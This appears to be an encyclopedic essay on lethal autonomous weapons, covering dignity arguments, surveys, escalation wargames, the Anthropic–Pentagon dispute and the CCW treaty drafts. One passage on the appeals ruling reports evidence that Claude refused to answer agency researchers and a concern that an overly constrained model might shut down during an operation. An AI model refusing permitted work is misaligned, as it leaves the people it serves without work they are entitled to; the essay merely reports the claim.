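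Amanda Sharkey thinks that autonomous weapons violate human dignity, but that war in general arguably does too, as do chemical and nuclear weapons. She supports a ban, but considers the machines' inability to understand human situations a more convincing reason for one than dignity. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* adds that supporters of a ban have not agreed on any feature that all autonomous weapons have, that no other weapons have, and that always violates dignity.

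A ban on autonomous weapons does not require a fault unique to them. States outlawed poison gas without outlawing war, and most have outlawed anti-personnel mines, which also kill without anyone deciding to attack the person who steps on them. If autonomous drones share their main fault with mines, that is a reason to treat the two alike. The comparison with gas is weaker because, as Skerker and colleagues point out, gas, napalm and similar weapons cause needless suffering, which autonomous weapons do not necessarily cause.

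Rosert and Sauer, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, disagree with Amanda Sharkey and would put the dignity argument first. If campaigners object mainly that the weapons cannot distinguish civilians from combatants, they reason, the weapons become acceptable once they can. Putting dignity first is therefore safer for campaigners who want a permanent ban. Robert Sparrow takes a middle position in *Robots and respect*. He finds the theoretical case that these weapons are evil in themselves weaker than critics have claimed, but still strong enough to justify demanding a prohibition.

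### If the machine would save lives

The dignity argument becomes harder to defend if autonomous weapons would kill fewer people by mistake. Suppose soldiers clearing a district would wrongly kill ten civilians, and autonomous weapons only six. Heyns would still forbid the weapons, because he thinks no benefit can outweigh the objection. Four more civilians would then die so that a person could make each decision to kill, which would be hard to justify to their families. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser consider their own objection serious, but think large enough benefits can outweigh it. This view is more plausible, but it means their objection alone cannot support an absolute ban.

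Asaro's proposal could make the choice less stark. If software advised the soldiers and they wrongly killed seven civilians, keeping a person in charge would mean one additional death instead of four. The conflict is greatest when a person cannot take part at all, for instance because jamming has cut the link.

### Whether algorithms decide anything

When the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet asked Vincent Boulanin of SIPRI whether algorithms would decide who lives, he replied that algorithms do not decide. He said they follow parameters that people have set, and the weapon selects from a library of targets.

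This is a good answer to anyone who imagines a machine forming a wish to kill, and it also weakens two of the arguments above. If the drone only applies a profile, the reasons behind the strike are the commander's, so Purves, Jenkins and Strawser have less to object to. Skerker and colleagues already concede that the user of a simple weapon does the killing.

This argument does not answer Heyns's objection and may even strengthen it. If the machine decides nothing and the commander approved only a description, nobody decided that this soldier should die. A comparable law would impose death on everyone who meets certain criteria and have a computer check the criteria and carry out the sentence. Legislators would have set the parameters, but a condemned person could still complain that nobody had considered their case.

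Boulanin's description also fits some weapons better than others. Engineers can specify the signals of a particular radar one by one, but a program that has learned to recognise soldiers from thousands of images follows criteria that nobody wrote down and that its users may not be able to state. For such a program, "parameters set by people" describes much looser control, since people only chose the images and approved the result.

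Boulanin raised a concern about mistakes rather than dignity when he told Cumhuriyet that the critical problem begins when the target is a person, because distinguishing a lawful target from a civilian is so complex.

### People and objects as targets

Missiles and radars have no dignity, so nobody wrongs them by reducing them to data or destroying them without reflection. The dignity argument therefore gives no reason to ban a ship's gun that shoots down missiles, although it would apply to the same gun if its crew set it to fire at swimmers.

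It is less clear how the objection applies to targets with people inside. If an autonomous drone destroys a tank, the crew die, and nobody has considered their deaths, just as nobody considered the death of the soldier on foot. On the ICRC's version, one can reply that the profile describes a tank, not a person, and that the crew die because of where they are, like the soldier in the shelled square. That reply doesn't work for Heyns's version, which requires someone to weigh every death. Taken strictly, his version would also restrict attacks on crewed tanks, aircraft and warships unless a person had decided to attack those particular vehicles.

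The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) recognised this difficulty. It concluded that concerns about human agency, responsibility and dignity might together rule out autonomous weapons that target people, and might also limit the use of such weapons against objects, depending on the danger to human life.

The ICRC proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people, but not those that target tanks and warships, mainly because of the legal risk of striking civilians or soldiers who have surrendered. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) adds that police or criminals could misuse weapons designed to target people. The distinction therefore rests on several arguments, including dignity, which explains why a weapon may target a missile but not a person better than it explains why a weapon may target a tank with people inside.

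### Public conscience and public opinion

Moral and political leaders repeated the objection in 2026. In his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January, Pope Leo XIV condemned a growing tendency among political and military leaders to evade responsibility by delegating life-and-death decisions to machines. On 25 August, UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who has long called autonomous weapons "morally repugnant", and the president of the ICRC jointly urged states to negotiate a binding treaty. The ICRC quotes them as warning that future generations would ask whether leaders had acted before the weapons "proliferated beyond control".

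Public opinion may matter legally as well as politically, because the Martens Clause refers to the dictates of public conscience. In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter reported a survey of 1,000 Americans, 55% of whom opposed autonomous weapons. Ipsos later ran two larger surveys for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. In the first, in December 2018, 61% of about 19,000 adults in 26 countries opposed using autonomous weapons in war and 22% supported it. The second, in 28 countries two years later, also found 61% opposed.

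In the 2018 Ipsos survey, 66% of those who opposed autonomous weapons, or about 40% of everyone surveyed, agreed that the weapons would cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill. But Ipsos introduced the question by mentioning that the United Nations was reviewing the weapons' strategic, legal and moral implications, which may have encouraged people to think of a moral problem. It also asked about autonomous weapons in general, so the results do not show how many opponents would accept a gun that shoots only at missiles.

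Public support for autonomous weapons can depend on the situation researchers describe. In two survey experiments reported in Michael Horowitz's *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016), Americans were more willing to support developing the weapons if other countries or armed groups were doing so, and much more willing to support using them if this would protect American troops. In *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2024), Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka found that Americans' attitudes depended strongly on whether they thought the weapons made more mistakes than systems operated by people, but found only limited evidence that people concerned about dignity were more likely to oppose them.

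Many people therefore seem to dislike the idea of machines killing, but would accept it if it kept troops safer or led to fewer mistakes. This attitude is closer to the view of Purves, Jenkins and Strawser than to Heyns's absolute rule. Heyns could still be right, since a majority can be wrong about what it owes an enemy soldier, but this attitude makes public conscience a weak basis for a ban that would hold even if the machines proved safer.

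## Military advantage, soldiers' safety, escalation and spread

Autonomous weapons could protect soldiers, which is a serious argument for accepting them, and armed forces have several others. Opponents reply that such weapons may leave every country less secure, even if they help one army win a battle.

### The military case

Jamming is the most immediate reason to want autonomy. A remotely piloted drone is of little use once the enemy cuts its radio link, but an autonomous one can keep searching and attack. Blanchard, a researcher at SIPRI, adds in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* that such weapons could operate in places too dangerous for people and ease shortages of troops at the front, and that an army can accept losing them if they are cheap.

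Speed matters most in defence. In SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, imagines that the United States has 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. He argues that a human operator might be unable to tell by eye what to shoot at, while an autonomous interceptor would pose little risk because it would be firing in space.

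According to ScienceBlog, researchers at RAND, an American research organisation that often works for the Pentagon, argue that AI favours large numbers of cheap machines over a few excellent ones. An F-35 fighter costs about $80 million. The same money would buy 1,600 drones at a hypothetical price of $50,000 each. If defenders shot down 95% of the drones, 80 would still get through.

An army with only 200 pilots could not fly 1,600 drones at once, so it would need software to do more of the work. But by the formula that SIPRI and the ICRC cite, supervising 20 armed drones takes a team of 41 people. Autonomy therefore relieves a shortage of soldiers mainly if the army supervises its weapons less closely than that formula recommends.

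Public evidence on how much autonomy adds in battle is limited. For *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues adapted a commercial tabletop wargame to include remotely operated and fully autonomous vehicles in small battles between American and Russian forces. They had to write the vehicles' performance into the rules, so the games could show how players might use such vehicles but not how well the vehicles would work.

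Some of the military advantages do not require a machine to select targets. A drone can keep following a vehicle its pilot has marked even if jamming cuts the link on the last stretch of its flight, and ships' guns already react to missiles faster than people can. New autonomous weapons would help most against targets that appear only after the communications link is lost, such as mobile launchers far behind enemy lines, but users also know least about who is near those targets.

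### Whether commanders owe it to their soldiers

The philosopher Bradley Strawser argued in *Moral Predators* (2010) that armies have a duty to use remotely piloted drones if these work as well as crewed aircraft. If a robot can defuse a bomb as well as a technician can, it is wrong to send the technician. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Commanders may expose soldiers to potentially lethal risk only if this helps to achieve a justified aim in a way that safer means cannot.
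2. An uncrewed weapon can achieve the same aim as effectively and as justly as a crewed one.
3. Commanders must therefore use the uncrewed weapon.

Strawser was defending aircraft whose pilots choose the targets. If the pilot already sits thousands of kilometres from the fighting, replacing the pilot with software makes no soldier safer. The duty favours autonomy only if the alternative would put someone in danger. This could be the case if jamming has grounded the piloted drones and the commander would otherwise send infantry, or if pilots work close enough to the front for the enemy to hunt them.

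The second premise is harder to meet when a machine selects the targets. Suppose ten attacking soldiers would die in an infantry assault on a trench, while using an autonomous weapon would save them but wrongly kill three civilians whom the infantry would have spared. Strawser's principle does not justify using the weapon, because the safer means must be no less just. But if both methods would harm civilians equally, ten soldiers would die because commanders insisted on using infantry for the sake of dignity.

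The duty also applies only to justified aims. A government that is fighting an unjust war can protect its soldiers best by ending it.

### How machines could escalate a crisis

Escalation is accidental if nobody intended the act that caused it, such as a misfire. It is inadvertent if one side acts on purpose without realising how strongly the other will react. Autonomous weapons could cause both. The think tank CNAS (2021) warns that competition may push armies to hand over control once combat becomes too fast for people, who might then be unable to manage escalation or end the war. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a related fear of "flash wars", a term that recalls the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading helped to drive American share prices sharply down before they largely recovered within the hour. Nobody has the authority to halt a battle between two hostile fleets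 in the way that an exchange can halt trading.

Faster responses leave people less time to stop an exchange of fire from escalating. Suppose the software on each of two opposing fleets fires back *k* times as many shots as its fleet received. One stray shot then leads to *k*<sup>n</sup> shots in the *n*th response. The exchange dies out if *k* is 0.8, but if *k* is 1.5, the tenth response consists of about 58 shots and, at two seconds per response, comes after only 20 seconds. Angry officers might escalate at the same rate, but if they took an hour over each decision, they would have ten hours to change their minds. A gun that shoots only at incoming missiles cannot cause this escalation, because it never fires at the other fleet.

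The best-known evidence comes from a wargame that RAND published in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). The wargame was set in a future where China dominated East Asia, the United States, Japan and South Korea tried to balance against it, and all four countries had autonomous systems. An article from Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation describes the moves. Japan and the United States held exercises with their ships' missile defences set to full autonomy, while China watched. On the advice of its AI, China then sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, which baffled the Americans. After the blockade failed, China sank an uncrewed cargo ship and shot down uncrewed aircraft that were hunting its submarines. Japan and the United States responded by sinking a crewed submarine, and China fired missiles at their fleets.

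Yuna Wong, the study's lead author, recalls in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that it was "a different game" after the first people died. RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. The Sasakawa account suggests that two other causes mattered at least as much. The Americans could not understand a move recommended by a machine, and the Chinese players may have thought it safe to attack uncrewed craft. Japan and the United States seem to have sunk the submarine deliberately, after deciding that China's behaviour had become unacceptable.

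In a wargame, RAND found that escalation was most likely when machines made the decisions and people were exposed to attack, and less likely when people made the decisions and machines took the losses. But Japan and the United States, which came closer to the second arrangement, lost the initiative to China. RAND called the study exploratory, and a different group of players might have behaved differently. Neither China nor the United States had deployed autonomous forces on a large scale in 2020. The game is therefore now best read as an early source of hypotheses.

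Later work has not settled the matter. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had AI players handle a border crisis between two nuclear-armed countries. They argue that nobody yet knows what causes AI to escalate. Their game also puts software in the place of leaders, which is a different danger from a munition that picks its own target.

Real incidents give mixed evidence about escalation. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike because the expected deaths seemed out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. The absence of a crew made restraint easier, although it may also have made Iran readier to shoot. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, an American F-16 pilot received a warning that a radar had locked on to the aircraft, fired at the radar and damaged it. The radar belonged to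 an American Patriot battery, and the exchange ended quickly because both were on the same side. There appears to be no documented case of autonomous weapons on opposing sides escalating a conflict by themselves, so the case for this danger rests on a plausible mechanism and a few wargames.

### Easier wars, hasty weapons and armed groups

Governments may also go to war more readily if they expect few of their own soldiers to die. A weapon that halves military deaths in each war saves no soldiers if it doubles the number of wars. Horowitz found that Americans were much more willing to support using autonomous weapons to protect their troops, which is consistent with this worry, but survey answers don't show that a government would decide to invade. The objection would also count against body armour and battlefield medicine, since they too reduce soldiers' deaths.

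Rivalry could lead countries to field weapons before testing them properly. Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* quotes a January 2026 memo in which US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called for "aggressively identifying and eliminating bureaucratic barriers" to military AI. It also cites Georgetown University researchers who analysed thousands of Chinese military procurement requests and found that China was building prototypes that could identify and strike targets on land, at sea and in space. This is good evidence that both countries are in a hurry, but it does not show that either has fielded an untested weapon. Commanders have a strong reason not to field one, because a faulty weapon may kill their own troops.

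Armed groups could obtain autonomous weapons more easily than nuclear ones, which require rare materials and large factories. Small drones are on sale to the public, and anyone who has a program can copy it. A group willing to kill civilians would also not have to solve the hardest engineering problem, which is writing software that can tell civilians from soldiers. The evidence so far is mostly about simpler weapons. Armed groups already use homemade mines, the crudest autonomous weapons, and Islamic State dropped grenades from commercial drones in Mosul, though people flew those drones.

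Limits on states would reduce the number of advanced weapons that thieves could steal or allies could pass on, but would do little to stop people from assembling drones from commercial parts. According to SIPRI, states have raised escalation and proliferation at the General Assembly in New York, but the expert group in Geneva has not addressed them.

### Whether one side should hold back alone

Suppose states A and B must each decide whether to field a weapon before testing is complete. Let *a* be the advantage to a state that fields it alone, which is also the other's loss. Let *e* be the expected cost of the weapon's errors to the state that fields it, and *s* the cost to both states of the escalation risk that each deployment adds. The results for A are:

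| | B waits | B fields early |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 0 | −*a* − *s* |
| A fields early | *a* − *e* − *s* | −*e* − 2*s* |

Whatever B does, fielding early changes A's result by *a* − *e* − *s*. If the advantage *a* is greater than *e* + *s*, both states will field the weapon, and both will be worse off than if both had waited. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and to escape it the states need an agreement they can trust. If the advantage is smaller than *e* + *s*, A should wait even if B does not.

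Whether restraint by one side is rational therefore depends on what it would give up. Breaking Defense (2024) reports on a CNAS and Hoover Institution wargame about how uncrewed craft can avoid collisions with Chinese ones. The expert players concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt new safety protocols even if China refused them or cheated. That is only their judgement, but it makes sense because a navy loses little by avoiding collisions. A state would lose far more by giving up autonomous missile defence while a rival kept its missiles.

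The model includes only the two states' own losses, so it may ignore civilians elsewhere or in enemy territory. A state still has legal duties towards civilians when its enemy breaks the law. If it cannot use a weapon lawfully, it must not use it, however large *a* is.

### Verifying a software change

States will trust an agreement more if they can check that others are keeping it. A software update may allow a drone to choose targets that its pilot used to choose, without changing how the drone looks. Governments are unlikely to show a rival the code that runs their weapons, and they could replace it after the inspectors left. According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation article, arms control will be much harder for autonomous weapons than for nuclear weapons, because many autonomous systems are software and use civilian technology.

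Inspectors could more easily check physical limits, such as how much fuel a munition carries. In 2013 Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control proposed that armed forces keep a sealed record of each engagement and register a cryptographic code computed from it. Any later change to the record would produce a different code. A state accused of cheating could then use the record to show that a person had chosen the target. The scheme would not reveal weapons that a state had kept off the register.

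States have largely respected the CCW's ban on blinding lasers, even though it has no inspection system. But those lasers offered a modest advantage, so states had less reason to cheat than they would with a weapon that could decide a battle.

Even a supplier may not know how an army uses its software. The AI company Anthropic prohibited the US military from using its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), this prohibition was purely contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it or of seeing directly what the military did with the model.

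### The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense

That prohibition led to the most public dispute so far about AI in autonomous weapons. In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

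Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, explained the refusal in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He was referring to weapons that select and engage targets with people entirely out of the loop. He wrote that such weapons might prove critical for national defence, and did not say that they were wrong in principle. He objected that today's most advanced AI was not reliable enough to run them and that proper guardrails did not yet exist. He added that Anthropic had offered to help improve reliability, but the department had not accepted. His objection is closer to Noel Sharkey's early doubts about what robots can do than to Christof Heyns's claim about dignity, and better technology could answer it.

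The department wanted a supplier that would not withdraw support mid-programme. Michael told the *All-In* podcast, SecurityWeek reported, that Anthropic had offered exceptions for the hypersonic missile and for drone swarms, but that he could not predict every use the military would need over the next 20 years. Anthropic disputes parts of his account. Hegseth accused the company of seeking "veto power" over military operations, although Amodei had said a day earlier that it had never objected to a particular operation.

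If Michael's account of the exceptions is right, the two sides disagreed less about missile defence than about who should judge when a weapon is reliable enough. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) describes a weapon that can stop a drone swarm almost instantly but has a small chance of firing on a civilian flight. Suppose the chance is one in a million for each aircraft. A system that assessed 2,000 civilian aircraft a day would fire on one about every 500 days on average, and testers would need about three million trials without an error to be confident that the rate was that low. Neither the developer nor the military is well placed to set the threshold alone, because the developer knows more about how the model fails and the military knows more about the threat and the alternatives.

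Anthropic refused the department's terms, but Google, OpenAI and xAI accepted them, according to SecurityWeek. Hiebert reports that OpenAI reached its deal on the day the department blacklisted Anthropic. OpenAI said it would provide its models only through the cloud, so that nobody could build them into weapons. This would rule out using them in a munition that keeps searching for targets after jamming cuts its link, but it would not by itself stop a model in the cloud from selecting targets for a weapon that was still connected.

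On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk" and barred military contractors from doing business with it. Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, although the department remained free to choose another supplier.

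On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority accepted that an overly constrained model might shut down and cause a military operation to fail. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the majority did not think this law required a malicious motive, while the dissenting judge did. The majority relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency. Lin's order describes what seems to be the same incident, in which the agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, so the refusal is weak evidence of how the military version would behave.

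On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably grant the rehearing. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December. The Department of War has stopped using Anthropic's products, a spokesperson says in MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk*.

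## Prohibition, restriction or existing law: the proposals and the negotiations

Anthropic's refusal bound only Anthropic, and the Pentagon soon had other suppliers. Only governments can set limits that apply to every army. For more than a decade, they have argued over whether to ban all autonomous weapons, ban some and restrict the rest, or rely on the existing law of armed conflict.

### Three options

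A general ban would forbid states to develop, make or use any weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself. Its advantage is that it leaves commanders little room to argue in wartime about whether a weapon is allowed. An officer under pressure may decide that a search area is small enough or that a street is probably empty, but can hardly deny that a weapon selects its own targets. The main difficulty is that the ban would also cover the guns that protect ships from missiles, so few governments that own them would sign.

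Campaigners can avoid this problem by how they define the weapons. In 2021 Human Rights Watch described killer robots as weapons that select and engage targets "without meaningful human control", so a ban on them would not cover a missile defence system that people properly control. But the ban's scope would then depend on what counts as meaningful control, and it would lose the simplicity that made it attractive.

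The two-tier approach would prohibit some autonomous weapons and limit how states develop and use the rest. It can treat a munition that hunts radars in an empty desert differently from one that hunts people in a town. Bruun and colleagues report in SIPRI's yearbook that support for this structure is growing in the Geneva talks. Its weakness is that states have to agree where to draw each line. The second tier is also likely to rely on words such as "adequate" and "appropriate", which each army would interpret for itself.

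Under the third option, states would make no new rules, although they might explain how the existing ones apply. Russia takes this position. Its delegate told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that he saw no convincing argument for further restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own forms of human control, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Existing law has the advantage of covering weapons that nobody foresaw, and a new rule based on the faults of today's software might one day forbid a weapon that would spare civilians. But governments disagree about what the law requires on the points that autonomy raises, such as how far in advance a person may judge a strike lawful. Austria warned the same meeting of "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations".

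### SIPRI's exercise with two imaginary munitions

Agreeing on two tiers of regulation is easier than agreeing on what each should contain. When diplomats ask which limits a weapon needs, the usual answer is that it depends on the weapon and where it is used. Bruun (2024), in *Towards a Two-Tiered Approach to Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, calls this the "context-dependency problem" and tries to avoid it by holding the context fixed.

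In January 2024, SIPRI brought 22 experts to Stockholm for two days. They included military lawyers and government advisers from six continents, as well as people from universities, campaign groups and the ICRC, and they spoke on condition that nobody would attribute their remarks to them. SIPRI gave them two invented loitering munitions. The Alpha-100 attacks armoured vehicles and the Beta-100 attacks people. The organisers varied the design and use of each munition, and the experts discussed three questions:

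- Which people and objects should an autonomous weapon never attack?
- Can anyone ever use such a weapon where civilians are present?
- How predictable, controllable and traceable must it be?

The experts seemed to agree that people should make decisions about targets, and that states should therefore prohibit or restrict any weapon or use that prevents people from making those decisions or being held responsible for them. They disagreed about which targets and surroundings were acceptable and about some ways of processing data. Some reasoned from different readings of IHL and others from ethics, human rights or security. Bruun observes that participants often set limits for ethical reasons but rarely explained those reasons in depth.

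Governments disagree on what the two tiers are. Bruun lists four proposals. One would put rules for developing weapons in the first tier and rules for using them in the second. Another would ban "fully" autonomous weapons and restrict "partially" autonomous ones. Bruun adopts a third, in which the first tier prohibits types and uses of weapon that would be unlawful in all circumstances, and the second sets limits and requirements for the rest. Bruun then suggests building both tiers around human agency, meaning the user's ability to reasonably anticipate and control the weapon's actions and effects. People must also be able to trace each use of force to whoever is responsible.

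Applied to some typical cases, this test would produce candidates such as these:

| What people must be able to do | Candidate for prohibition | Candidate for limits and requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipate what the weapon will attack | A munition that learns new kinds of target after launch | A munition with a fixed, tested profile, if users know its flaws |
| Control its effects | A munition that roams a populated region until it finds a match | A munition that searches a small area for fifteen minutes |
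| Trace its strikes to someone | A munition that nobody in particular has authorised | A munition that a named officer launches and whose logs the army keeps |

The test does not settle what to do about the Beta-100, because a commander who sends it over an enemy trench may anticipate quite well that it will attack the soldiers there. Prohibiting it requires a further reason, either that nobody can foresee which soldiers will surrender or that machines should not select people at all. If engineers enabled the munition to recognise a surrender, only the second reason would still apply.

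Two loitering munitions cannot represent every autonomous weapon, and experts who speak anonymously do not commit their governments. The exercise is more useful for finding out why people disagree than for predicting what states will sign.

### Restating the law or adding to it

A first tier that covers only weapons already unlawful in all circumstances would prohibit nothing that an army may lawfully do today. In much of the drafting, states are choosing between writing down what the law already requires of them and agreeing to give up something it now allows. A clause does the second if it would make any currently lawful attack unlawful.

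In 2023, Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States proposed draft articles based on international humanitarian law. The same year, fourteen other states, including Argentina, Nigeria, Panama and the Philippines, proposed a complete sixth protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons that relied on meaningful human control.

Restating existing law can be useful. Several military powers, including the United States, India and Israel, have never joined Additional Protocol I, and a new text could explicitly commit them to rules that they now accept only in part. It could also settle disagreements about what the law means. But governments may assume that a list of prohibitions is complete and treat any weapon missing from it as approved.

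Adding to the law requires a reason from outside existing law. A government that accepts only arguments based on existing IHL will reject most additions from the start, which is why states argue over whether ethics and human rights belong in the text.

### The draft of December 2025

The GGE on LAWS's draft of December 2025 mostly restates existing law. It was provisional, since nothing counted as agreed until everything was. It would have prohibited:

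- using LAWS that by nature cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate or have no lawful use for some other reason;
- using LAWS if nobody can anticipate and limit their effects in an attack as IHL requires in the circumstances;
- attacking civilians or civilian objects with LAWS;
- making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring LAWS that have no lawful use, apart from the few that armies need for training and countermeasures.

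The ban on attacking civilians repeats a rule that already binds everyone. The clause on effects is more useful because it can prohibit a munition near a town and permit the same munition in a desert. The clause on making and transferring weapons goes beyond the rules on attacks and would apply to manufacturers and exporters. But it covers only weapons with no lawful use, and a manufacturer can nearly always identify a lawful use, such as firing at warships in the open ocean.

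The draft's main provision on people states that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to ensure that LAWS comply with international law. States should secure it through five measures:

1. They operate the weapons under a responsible chain of command, in which a person assesses the legal obligations and gives due regard to ethical considerations.
2. They limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, so that users can anticipate and control the effects.
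3. They ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, for example by learning during the mission.
4. They ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can destroy or disable itself, or both.
5. They confine it to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

The third measure would stop a munition from learning in flight to treat buses as targets, although the word "significantly" would allow smaller changes. All five measures follow the word "should", so a government could accept the provision and skip a measure if it believed it had secured control in another way.

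According to Bruun and colleagues, most states endorsed the combination of control and judgement because each serves a different purpose. The qualifier "context-appropriate" also helped, since governments that demand meaningful human control and governments that prefer looser "human involvement" could support the same wording. India and Israel had reservations and asked, for instance, whether the phrase would require control during design, deployment and use alike.

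### What changed by September 2026

UNODA, the United Nations' disarmament office, lists a further version of the text dated 5 June, a draft final report dated 7 July and a revision dated 3 September, the day before the group adopted its report.

The ICRC's August working paper shows that the July draft again required LAWS to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, which the December draft had not, but no longer confined the weapons to military objects. Human Rights Watch reports that the final version dropped the restored requirements, removed references to design and development, cut the reference to ethical considerations, and narrowed the scope from all international law to IHL. It names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on changes. Austria told the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had brought some of the changes at the last minute.

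The loss of references to design is important because engineers can build in some limits, such as a small fuel tank, only while they are designing a weapon. The text keeps the duty to review new weapons, however, so governments must still examine a weapon's design before using it. The narrower scope excludes police use, which human rights law governs. Without the mention of ethics, critics who object to a machine killing a soldier even in a lawful attack cannot cite the text in support.

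The effect of removing the predictability requirement is harder to judge. The report still restricts systems that cannot comply with IHL, and a commander who has no idea what a munition will do cannot limit its effects. But testers can measure a weapon's predictability before a war, whereas compliance with a duty to limit effects may be examined only after an attack has gone wrong.

The group also changed "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement". "Human" described both nouns in the earlier wording, but a government could now argue that it describes only judgement and that software may exercise the control. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the earlier wording but accepted the new one because the text makes clear that people exercise the control. If that clarification holds, the change makes little practical difference, though it shows how much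 some delegations wanted to keep their freedom to automate.

Human Rights Watch still considers the report a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. It contains an agreed description of the weapons and affirms that complying with the law requires human control and judgement.

### The two rules the ICRC wanted to add

The ICRC had also called the July draft a strong basis for negotiations, but it asked for two additions so that the text would not "merely restate" IHL. One would prohibit states from developing or using LAWS that are triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. The other would restrict the targets of LAWS to military objectives by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships.

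The words "presence, proximity or contact" also appear in the 1997 mine treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine, so their meaning is familiar. Using them puts a drone that seeks out and attacks soldiers in a similar category to mines. The ICRC's rule covers a weapon's use as well as its design.

Both rules would prohibit some attacks that are now lawful. An army may now attack a bus while it carries troops, provided that the attack complies with the other rules, but under the ICRC's proposal a person would have to select the bus rather than leave an autonomous munition to find it. The same would apply to a bridge that the enemy needs for an advance and to a civilian truck that fighters have taken over.

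The rule would disadvantage some forces more than others. Armed groups often rely on civilian vehicles, so it would protect many of their vehicles from autonomous attack while leaving a regular army's tanks exposed. A state facing massed infantry could not send autonomous drones against the soldiers when jamming had cut its pilots' links. It could still use artillery, piloted drones or autonomous weapons against the vehicles that carried them. Whether these limits are acceptable depends on how often autonomous weapons would otherwise strike civilians or soldiers who were wounded or had surrendered. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which that risk would not be significant.

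The restriction on objects came closer to agreement than the ban on targeting people. The ICRC treats the phrase "military objects" in the December draft as an earlier version of the restriction, and wanted the group to restore it. The draft report contained no ban on targeting people.

### Whether human control is already a legal duty

States also disagree about whether the provision on human control restates existing law. Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC argue that IHL already requires human control and judgement, though no treaty says so in those words. According to Bruun and colleagues, the United States regards control and judgement as useful guidance on complying with the law, but not as existing legal requirements.

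Suppose an army launches a munition without meaningful human control, and it happens to hit only lawful targets and harm no civilians. The army has still broken the law if control is a duty. If control is only a means, the army may have taken a foolish risk, but the lack of control is not in itself a violation.

The disagreement also affects how much a treaty would change. In Austria's view, a clause requiring human control would write down a duty that states already have, while in the United States' view it would create a new one. Each side can therefore describe the other's reading as the radical one, but both can sign a text that uses a phrase such as "is needed to ensure" compliance.

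Just before the group adopted the report, Türkiye's delegate said that its references to control and human judgement do not create legal standards beyond existing IHL, according to the United Nations transcript. The delegate added that nobody should read them as requiring constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. Türkiye also reads "must" as reflecting only each state's existing obligations. It has not joined Additional Protocol I, and it does not accept that the provisions reflect customary law, which would bind states regardless of the treaties they had signed.

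A statement of this kind binds nobody else, and much of it is reasonable. A missile defence could not work under constant direct control, and Article 36, Horowitz and Scharre do not ask for that. But if each government may decide for itself what it was already obliged to do, the word "must" adds very little. Türkiye joined the consensus while opposing any use of the group's work as a step towards a binding treaty, so agreement on the wording does not mean that states agree on what should come next.

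### From the 2019 principles to the votes in New York

The GGE first agreed on general principles. By 2019 it had accepted that IHL applies to LAWS and that people must remain responsible for decisions to use them, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. These principles ruled out blaming a machine but did not establish which weapons were unacceptable.

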